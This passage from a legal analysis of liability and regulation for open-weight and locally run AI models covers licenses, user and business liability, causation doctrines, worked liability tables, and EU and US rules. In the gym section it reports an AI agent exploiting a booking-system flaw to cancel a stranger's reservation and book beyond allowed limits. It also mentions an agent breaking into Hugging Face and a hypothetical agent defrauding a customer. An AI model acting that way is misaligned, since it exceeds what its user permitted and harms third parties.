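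Permissions matter most for AI agents, because an agent can do damage before the user reads anything. Suppose an agent has access to a user's whole disk and deletes ten years of photographs while tidying a folder. The app's maker could have limited it to that folder or required a click before any deletion. Both precautions are small burdens compared with the loss, so leaving them out is hard to defend. If the maker included them and the user turned them off, the user bears much more of the blame.

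Even then, the maker could be liable, because a switch that turns off every confirmation could fall under New York's exception for products purposely built to work without a safety feature. An app maker would have a better defense if users had to rewrite the code to disable the safeguard. For users who need an agent to work overnight without asking permission, a maker could offer a narrower setting, such as one that lets the agent change copies of files but not the originals.

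### What licenses can settle

Software licenses divide risk between the people who agree to them. Under the widely used MIT and Apache licenses, developers supply a model "as is," meaning without any promise that it works, and disclaim liability for losses. If the diet company has to refund its customers because its app fails, the disclaimer will probably stop the company from recovering the money from the model's developer.

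The injured woman never agreed to the developer's license, so it doesn't limit her claim. The same is true of a stranger whose computer someone attacks with a model. Even a person who accepted the license can often sue over an injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement on product liability, a disclaimer doesn't bar an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. Negligence claims are less certain, because many states enforce some waivers that adults sign. A minor can usually cancel a contract.

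Some developers also publish an acceptable use policy, a list of things people may not do with the model. Chae and colleagues found one for only 106 of the 500 models in their sample, or 21.2%. Permissive licenses, mostly Apache or MIT, covered 307 models and let people use the weights for almost anything. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it.

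A policy like Alibaba's is difficult to enforce. American courts are often skeptical of linked terms that users don't have to accept, especially if the user had no reason to know about them. The policy may also contradict the license. If the Apache license gives someone broad permission to use a model, a separate web page restricting that use may have no effect. Meta avoids this problem with Llama by writing its use policy into the license, but it still can't see what people do with their copies.

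It is also unclear whether these licenses cover model weights. They are mainly copyright licenses, and Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because copyright requires a human author. The question is unsettled, but if they are right, a developer would have to rely on contract law and prove that the user agreed to the terms.

Even an unenforceable policy can be useful evidence in an injury case. If the developer's policy banned medical and dietary advice, the developer could argue that the diet company misused the model. The woman's lawyer could answer that the ban proves the developer foresaw this use and relied on a web page to prevent it.

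Licenses can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Meta's Llama license requires users to indemnify Meta against other people's claims over their use of the model. An indemnity doesn't stop the woman from suing the developer. If she wins, the developer has to pay her and then try to recover the money from whoever made the promise. It might succeed against a diet company with insurance, but it would have to find the hobbyist before it could try to recover anything from them.

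## What is the user liable for, and can a victim find and collect from the user?

A user who deliberately harms someone with a local model is as liable as if they had used any other tool. A careless user usually has to pay for injuries but often not for purely financial losses, and a business is generally liable for what its staff do with its model. Collecting the money is often harder than establishing liability. The users most clearly at fault tend to be hard to find and to have little money, so a victim's best chance of compensation is usually a claim against a business.

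### Deliberate wrongdoers

Someone who uses AI-written emails to trick people out of their savings commits fraud, whether the model ran in a data center or on a laptop. A victim who sues the sender wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective or that the sender was careless. Because fraud is an intentional wrong, the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss wouldn't block the suit either. If a criminal court convicts the sender, it can also order repayment without a separate lawsuit, but the victim can still collect only what the sender is able to pay.

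Doing everything at home can affect a user's liability for one kind of crime. Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitalia, and made hundreds of sexual images of young children. The Independent, citing a court filing, reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them abuse material. The government charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16.

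A trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on August 25, 2026, a federal appeals court agreed in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026). The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government can't punish people merely for having obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for abuse images of real children, who are harmed when the images are made and shared. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without real children. The government conceded that Anderegg's images show no actual child, so the appeals court applied *Stanley*.

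In the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the appeals judges considered four dangers the government raised. Offenders might use artificial images to groom children. The images might make abuse seem normal, or sustain the market for images of real children. And as artificial images become more convincing, investigators may struggle to prove that a picture shows a real child, or waste time looking for children who don't exist. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and the judges considered themselves bound by that decision. They noted that stronger evidence directly linking artificial images to abuse could still change the result, but the government had mostly repeated its old arguments.

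The fourth argument is much stronger than it was in 2002, when computer-generated images were easier to recognize. Two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the Court should clarify the law.

The ruling gives people who generate such images only limited protection. It left the other three charges in place, and anyone who generates an image at home has also produced it. The appeals court has not decided whether the production charge holds up, but if it does, prosecutors may not need the possession charge. The ruling also doesn't cover altered photographs of real children. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, because the First Amendment doesn't protect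 obscenity even when the children are fictional.

Nobody knows how much of this material comes from local models. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the main American clearinghouse for reports, has told Congress that AI-generated images increasingly burden investigators. But most of its reports come from online platforms, so they don't include images that never leave the user's computer. Bengio and colleagues' finding that offenders mostly use modified open-weight generators suggests that the unreported share could be large.

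### The agent that hacked a gym

Most users don't intend any harm. In August 2026, for example, ABC News reported on an Australian, identified only as Andrew, whose AI agent hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a class. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* says the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, using Anthropic's hosted Claude. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, so it canceled a stranger's place on the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) adds that Andrew then had the agent draft an email warning the software company about the flaw, and approved the draft.

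How careless Andrew was depends on whether he knew what the agent had done before. It had used a security flaw to book him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). If he knew this when he asked the agent to move him up the list, he had reason to expect it to do something similar. If he didn't, his request was about as innocent as asking a friend to call the gym.

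Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told ABC News that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. He named the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable booking system as possible defendants, and said the question is unsettled in Australia.

In the United States, the stranger would probably lose a negligence claim against Andrew, because losing a place in line is neither a physical injury nor damage to property. But suppose Andrew had asked the agent to get him an earlier appointment at a heart clinic, and it canceled a stranger's urgent scan. If the stranger then had a heart attack that the scan would have helped prevent, Andrew would owe an ordinary duty of care. A jury would ask whether a careful person would have approved each step before letting an agent change bookings in a system that other patients depend on.

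Official advice could help the jury decide. The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person approve their actions, especially when other people could be affected. This advice isn't law, and few home users will read it, but warnings like this make it harder for later users to argue that nobody could have expected such behavior.

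The clinic would share the blame if its system let anyone cancel anyone else's appointment. ASD also told organizations to check the identity of people who use their services. The stranger might do better to sue the clinic than the user, because the clinic had a direct responsibility to the stranger as its patient and is more likely to be insured.

### What changes if the agent's model is local

Andrew's agent caused the damage while using a model hosted by Anthropic, which has account checks and filters, so hosting doesn't reliably prevent this kind of accident. But hosting does give the victim another possible defendant. Anthropic could in principle have detected the agent's behavior as it happened, and a lawyer could ask why it didn't. If the model had been downloaded, only Andrew could have been watching the agent, so any case against the developer would depend on how the developer had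 tested the model.

A user who runs the model locally also makes more of the decisions. Andrew would have chosen which version to download, what it could access and whether to keep a filter. If a user picks a version without refusals and lets it act overnight on other people's systems, a jury could easily call both choices careless. Someone who installs a popular app and keeps its default settings has a much better defense, and can argue that the app's maker is responsible.

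Running the model locally wouldn't make it harder to discover that Andrew's agent was responsible, because the booking system presumably recorded which account sent the cancellation. Finding out what he had told the agent to do would be harder. If Anthropic had hosted the model, it might have a copy of the exchange, but with a local model the only copy could be on Andrew's computer.

### Is an agent like an employee?

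Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit as part of their jobs, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would treat AI agents in a similar way. The heart patient would have to show that the agent did something that would be a legal wrong if a person had done it, but would not have to show that Andrew was careless.

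Vicarious liability would give some victims a claim they don't have now. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer without being told to. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer has trouble recovering because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan, who opposes relying on vicarious liability, admits that it could help here. The shop owner would have to pay for the agent's fraud, just as an employer would have to pay for a salesperson's fraud on the job.

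But he has several objections. An employer isn't liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. If an agent meant to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them, the user probably wouldn't be liable. Canceling the stranger's scan, by contrast, was closely related to getting Andrew an earlier one. Applied to AI, the rule has the odd result that a more erratic agent gives its user a better defense.

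It is also hard to say when an agent has been negligent. A court can easily see that an agent that hires a hitman has done wrong, but a model that suggests the wrong diagnosis may not have gone through any reasoning that a court could examine. One solution is to compare the model's error rate with competent doctors' error rate, but Ramakrishnan points out that this stops working once most doctors use the same model. The doctors' error rate is then the same as the model's, so the model can never be negligent by that standard.

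Under vicarious liability, the developer of a downloaded model usually wouldn't be liable for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a nonprofit that trains a young man who later commits a wrong while working for someone else. He isn't acting on the nonprofit's behalf, and a model running on a user's laptop likewise acts on behalf of the user rather than the developer. Treating AI agents like employees would therefore put more of the liability on home users, many of whom couldn't pay, and would do little to make developers more careful.

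Negligence law can provide some of the same benefits by letting jurors infer carelessness from the accident itself. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for developers whose models behave in clearly unacceptable ways. If the model ran locally, the developer could respond that the user had changed the weights or turned off the confirmations, and the victim would need access to the user's computer to check.

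### "The AI did it" is no defense in California

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it applies to a person running an agent on a laptop as well as to OpenAI.

Some AI developers have tried the argument that the law blocks, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which it had worked. The committee gives a Canadian example, in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline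 to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

AB 316 doesn't make users liable for everything their agents do. Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Andrew lived in California, he couldn't avoid liability just by saying that the agent acted on its own. He could argue that he had no reason to expect it to cancel a stranger's booking and that the booking company had left its system open, and a jury might accept both points.

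The two arguments are more alike than they sound, because an agent's independence is often what made its behavior hard to foresee. The law may mainly change how defendants phrase their case. It also doesn't help a victim who can't identify the user.

### Businesses that run their own models

A business is a much better defendant. Suppose a clinic runs a downloaded model on its own server, and a nurse sends a patient the dose the model suggests without checking that it is safe. The dose is far too high. Because the nurse was working for the clinic, the clinic has to pay for the nurse's carelessness even if its management did nothing wrong. The patient could also argue that management was itself careless, for example by never testing the model on drug doses or never training staff to check its answers.

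Courts know how to judge this kind of claim. Ramakrishnan notes that when someone accuses a company of poor supervision, courts look at accident rates and the quality of training, not at what happened in the employee's brain. A court could similarly ask the clinic how often the model had been wrong before, who knew about it and what they did, so the patient wouldn't need an expert to explain the model's weights.

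The clinic isn't automatically liable if a receptionist secretly uses the model on its server at night to write fake bank emails, because that serves none of the clinic's purposes. The victims would have to show that the clinic carelessly let this happen, and they would again face the limits on claims for lost money.

Whether a patient gets paid often depends on insurance, and some policies now exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A clinic's malpractice policy may still cover a nurse's mistake. The policy's wording matters because the clinic will say that the nurse caused the injury by not checking the dose, and the insurer may say that the AI did.

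With an insurance exclusion, the clinic still owes the same amount but has to pay it from its own funds. A large hospital can do that, but a small practice may go bankrupt. A business that uses a hosted model may be able to get the provider to agree to cover some losses. The free licenses that come with most downloaded models include no such agreement, so a small business that saves money by running its own model may be taking on more risk than it realizes.

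Individuals' insurance has similar gaps. Home insurance often covers accidental injuries to other people, but liability policies generally don't cover harm the policyholder intended. A user who commits fraud is therefore the least likely to have an insurer who will pay.

### Finding the user

People who run models locally are harder to find because no provider has logs of their use. *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (Moody, 2026) describes this problem for copyright owners, and victims of fraud and hacking face it too.

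But the provider's records are only one way to find someone. Police found Anderegg without any help from the company that trained Stable Diffusion. Running the model locally hid what he was making until he sent images to a minor on Instagram. Meta noticed the suspicious images and reported them to NCMEC, and investigators linked the account to him. His messages also explained how he had made the images. Investigators then searched his home and obtained his laptop and phones.

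Most crimes against strangers involve similar contact. A fraudster has to send the emails and receive the money, and a hacker has to connect to the victim's network. These steps leave records with email companies, banks and internet providers, though a skilled criminal can disguise the trail with stolen accounts or servers abroad. Local models make little difference to this part of the search. They matter more when several people had access to the same account or network, because an AI provider's log could have shown who asked for what.

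Once investigators have a suspect's computer, they may learn as much from it as they could from a provider. In June 2026, a federal jury in Missouri convicted a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images. He had used an AI website, not a local model, but the Justice Department said data on his computer showed how he had made the images and what he had searched for online. A local user's computer may hold even more, including the model, any changes to it and saved conversations.

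Unlike the police, a victim can't get a warrant to seize a computer. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order an email company or internet provider to identify the account holder, but this costs money and may lead only to a false name. If the victim finds the user, a court can order the user to hand over files. By then the user may have deleted them. Courts can penalize people who destroy evidence on purpose, but the victim first has to show that the evidence existed.

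Hosted records may also be gone by the time a victim asks for them, because companies delete logs and a fraud can take months to discover. But a provider usually has no reason to protect a fraudster, whereas the owner of a local computer may be the fraudster and want to hide the evidence.

### How courts relax the proof of causation

Courts often require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless, as the court did in *Zuchowicz*. They are especially lenient if the victim has gathered all reasonably available evidence, according to the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, which Ramakrishnan quotes.

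One of his examples is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A sailor fell overboard, and the captain didn't turn back to look for him because no one had seen him for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court still made the defendant pay in full.

A California case he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), could be especially useful against a business. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and there were no witnesses. The court required the motel to prove that its failure hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The patient could make the same argument about a clinic that ran a medical model without keeping logs, because this both made the error harder to catch and deprived the patient of the means to prove it.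 A court might well find this persuasive if other clinics routinely keep such records.

These cases don't help a victim who can't identify a defendant, because in each of them everyone knew which ship or motel was involved. California's highest court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a lawsuit over DES, a drug given to pregnant women that injured some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the daughters often couldn't tell whose version their mothers had taken. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market.

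Victims of anonymous attackers would have a weaker case for a similar rule against developers, because the DES companies sold essentially the same drug, while AI models differ greatly in what they can do and how carefully their developers tested them. A court would also have to estimate each model's share of attacks, and download counts would be a poor guide to that share.

Another approach is to make defendants disclose more. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) proposes keeping liability based on fault but reducing the victim's burden through transparency duties and disclosure rules. It also argues that a provider shouldn't automatically escape liability because a user directly caused the harm. Disclosure works well against companies that have records of how people used their models, but the developer of a downloaded model could disclose little beyond the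 tests it ran.

### What a claim is worth

A simple formula shows how these problems combine:

Expected liability = chance of tracing the user × chance that a court finds the user liable × the smaller of the damage and the user's assets

The last term reflects that nobody can collect more than the user has, including any insurance. The second probability applies only to users the victim has already found. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works, and they leave out legal costs.

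| User | Tracing | Liability | Damage | Assets and insurance | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster, hosted model | 30% | 90% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $1,350 |
| Fraudster, local model | 10% | 90% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $450 |
| Careless home user, hosted model | 80% | 50% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Careless home user, local model | 80% | 40% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $32,000 |
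| Insured clinic, hosted or local model | 95% | 60% | $2 million | $10 million | $1.14 million |
| Small clinic with an AI exclusion, local model | 95% | 60% | $2 million | $500,000 | $285,000 |

Andrew, with his agent at the heart clinic, is the careless user. The clinic's records lead to him whether a provider hosts the model or he runs it himself, but without a provider's logs it is harder to prove what he told the agent to do. Patients can easily find the businesses because they know where they were treated.

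The teacher can expect to recover less than 1% of her loss if the fraudster used a local model, and about 2%, or three times as much, if the fraudster used a hosted one. Even if she were certain to find the fraudster and win, she could collect only $5,000, which she might have to share with other victims. No lawyer would take her case for a share of the proceeds. Better logs could help the police stop the fraudster sooner, but they wouldn't get her savings back.

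For the patient, whether the clinic can pay matters more than whether it can be traced. The insured clinic's expected liability is 57% of the damage, and the exclusion reduces it to about 14% for the same injury and model. Whether a business is insured for the harm can therefore matter far more to a victim than whether its model is hosted or local.

The formula also shows how much the threat of a lawsuit deters each user. A fraudster who expects to pay $450 for stealing $60,000 has little reason to worry about lawsuits, so only criminal law is likely to deter them. The insured clinic faces a serious expected cost, and its insurer may require testing and records before covering it.

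### Why harder tracing can reward the riskier release

Developers also benefit when nobody can trace an attack. Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, knowing that publishing them makes misuse more likely. Victims will often struggle to prove that an attacker used the published model, whereas if the model is hosted, they may be able to use its logs as proof. The need to prove causation can therefore give the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release.

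Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals would use the hosted version in 10 attacks a year and the downloadable one in 20, and that each attack costs its victim $2 million. In half the attacks with the hosted version, victims can prove which model the attacker used, but they can do so in only 5% of attacks with the downloadable one. Because publishing the weights is riskier, a court is more likely to find it negligent, so the chance of liability in a proven case is 30% for the downloadable version, compared with 20% for the hosted one.

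| | Hosted | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage a year | $20 million | $40 million |
| Attacks traced to the model | 5 | 1 |
| Expected liability under negligence | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Expected liability under strict liability | $10 million | $2 million |

In this example, publishing the weights doubles the damage but reduces what the developer expects to pay under negligence by 70%, which saves it $1.4 million a year. Under strict liability, publishing saves it $8 million a year. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence at least works against this incentive, because a developer that chooses the riskier release without good reason is more likely to lose in court. Strict liability does not, since the developer pays in every proven case regardless of how it released the model.

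The numbers support his comparison but also show the limits of negligence liability. With only one traced attack a year, the developer's expected liability for publishing the weights would reach the hosted figure of $2 million only if it were certain to lose in court. When attacks are much harder to trace for one kind of release, a greater chance of losing can't offset the smaller number of traced attacks.

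If courts accepted weaker evidence of causation and victims could link the downloadable model to 25% of the attacks, the developer would expect to pay $3 million under negligence, more than if it hosted the model. But courts would also make more mistakes, and some developers would pay for attacks that criminals carried out with somebody else's model.

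## What do current regulations require of those who publish weights?

Current regulations mostly require developers to document a model when they release it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess the dangers before release and report serious incidents afterward. Regulators can't see what happens on users' own hardware any better than developers can, so they have the most influence at release. The main rules in Europe and the United States don't give injured people a right to compensation, and regulators can't use them to retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

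### What commercial developers owe in the EU

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The provider is normally the developer that first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading weights to a public repository as supplying the model, and treat the company that uploaded them, not the repository, as the provider. Volunteers who publish a model outside any business are probably not covered. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

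The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text. By that estimate, the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. A 27-billion-parameter model for home use, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take about 5 × 10²⁴, nearly 50 times the threshold.

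Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give businesses the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary. Keeping these two requirements makes sense because published weights reveal little about the training data.

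To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the model's structure and instructions for use, under a license that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. A license doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use, or if it requires companies with very many users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama license does. The Commission does accept narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

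Before the Commission published its guidelines, De Gregorio (2025) worried in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that "open source" in the Act might require public training data, which would exclude most open-weight models. The Commission's conditions for the exemption don't require public training data, and they let a developer sell optional support or a premium version. The same release may still count as commercial under the product liability directive, so a developer can be exempt from documenting a model but still liable for injuries it causes.

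### Why the most powerful models lose the exemption

The exemption excuses developers of open models from some paperwork on the assumption that these models are already fairly transparent. But transparency doesn't make a model that can attack a power grid any safer, so the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as many.

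Providers of these models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. They must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computing used to train it suggests, but the Commission won't remove a model from the category because of its safeguards. This is right for open weights, since users can remove most safeguards.

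Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which includes the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it promise not to release a model unless they have found its risks acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy." Taken literally, this standard is demanding for open weights, because filtering the training data, the most durable safeguard so far, does little against hacking. The code also suggests initially limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights.

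Under the code, the duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, so each release of a powerful open model can relax the security duties for weaker closed models.

Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation counts only the parameters used for each token. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold even if the model has a trillion parameters in total. Most models that fit on a gaming graphics card will also fall below it. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and it may have to use that power more often as small models improve.

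### Reporting incidents the developer didn't see

The EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. The law firm adds that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Recital 115* applies the reporting duty to incidents that result from a model's development or use, so the duty continues after a developer has given up control of the model.

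*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that hosts its models can check its own records after such an event. If the attacker who shut down the hospital's network had used downloaded weights instead, the developer would learn of the attack only if the police, the hospital or a researcher identified the model. The developer would then have to report what it knew, but it presumably wouldn't break the law by failing to report an attack it had no way of discovering.

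The code requires its signatories to monitor models after release and gives eleven examples of how. Logging a model's inputs and outputs works mainly for hosted models. Developers of open-weight models can still set up a channel for anonymous reports, pay people who find faults, and search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

De Gregorio, writing about an earlier draft of the code, argues that such monitoring doesn't address the dangers of weights that are already public. He is right that monitoring won't stop an attack, but a developer that finds criminals recommending its model to each other learns something important before publishing its next one.

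### What the Commission can order since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, and require providers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It plans to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks aren't enough.

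The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if a company withholds information or refuses access to a model. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement by national regulators that has slowed the EU's privacy law. Developers that released a model before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

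Open weights make testing easier for regulators, who can download the model without asking the developer. A recall is much less useful, because it can't remove copies from private machines. The threat of a fine probably matters more, because a developer has to consider it before publishing.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is small. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38.

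The AI Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation. A violation might still help someone prove a defect under the product liability directive, but only if the duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory safety rules, which is an open question.

### The ban on nudification tools

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. Much of it simplifies the Act or changes who enforces it. For example, the AI Office now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy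 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

A supplier breaks the ban if its system is meant for making such images. It also breaks the ban if it hasn't taken reasonable precautions and people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images without "significant technical modification." For example, a company might offer a free image generator that runs on a laptop, with a filter that users can disable by deleting one line of code. Deleting a line is hardly a significant modification, so the company probably needs a stronger safeguard, such as removing sexual images from the training data. The company has a much better defense if users have to retrain the model to make the images.

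The European Parliament and Council expect suppliers to correct reported misuse as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. Recital 12 specifically mentions open-source releases. The developer of a downloadable generator would probably have to fix only the version it still offers, because it can't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until someone adds a program to run it. The ban is therefore easier to enforce against the app maker than against a developer that publishes only weights. It may not cover volunteers who supply the tool outside any business.

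A person who uses a local model to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo may also be exempt, because the Act's rules for users generally exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. Soares describes this exception in connection with new labeling duties. The omnibus doesn't replace criminal law, though, and victims can still sue under national laws on privacy and dignity.

### California and New York

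California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It applies to open releases because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. The developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

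Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is especially useful for open weights because a hospital or security researcher may know about an attack before the developer does. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It probably wouldn't cover one patient's death after an attack on a hospital, and certainly not the theft of a retired teacher's savings.

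Only California's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the state has no power to recall a model. A victim can't sue under the law, but a broken promise in a published safety framework could be useful evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act doesn't let victims sue or let the state recall a model.

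Both laws rely on a very high threshold. By the estimate above, a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would need more than 400 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. Many capable open-weight models will therefore fall outside both laws.

### What the federal government can do before publication

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this has become a licensing system in practice, though not officially, because OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early testing is more valuable for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't withdraw published weights if testers find a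 problem later. The testing helps only if the developer takes part and acts on the results.

On September 29, companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights, so the audits could examine how they decide whether to release them. The government could not use the accord to recall a model, and victims could not use it to claim compensation.

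Export controls are compulsory, but they work best on hosted models. Anthropic could obey the June 2026 order by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it had published the weights a month earlier, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded. American export rules also generally exclude technology that is freely available to the public.

| Rule | Covers open release? | Lets victims claim compensation? | Can anyone recall the model? |
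|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if commercial | No | The Commission can order it, but private copies remain |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers above a similar threshold | No | No |
| Federal testing before release | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | No |
| September accord | Yes, for companies that signed | No | No |
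| Export controls | Little effect once weights are public | No | No |

### A developer outside both jurisdictions

Suppose a Chinese company with no office in Europe or the United States uploads a powerful model to an American repository, where anyone can download it for free. It does this to attract customers to its paid service.

The EU's AI Act applies to a company if people in the EU can download its model, even if the company is based elsewhere. If the model has systemic risk, the company must carry out all the safety duties and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It doesn't need a representative if the model has no systemic risk and the license is open enough. The European Commission then has nobody in the EU to contact about the model, even if the company has ignored the copyright rules.

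Enforcement is harder still, because the Commission can fine the company, but a company with no money or customers in Europe may not pay. European businesses that want to use the model may press for proper documentation, which gives a developer with commercial ambitions some reason to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI as signatories, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.AI or Meta. Signing is optional, so declining doesn't break the law, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

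A foreign developer can also clearly exclude the EU in its license. If a European company then builds the model into a product, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Regulators can then act against the company, but it may not know how the developer trained or tested the model. This rule also doesn't address a private person who ignores the license and downloads the weights.

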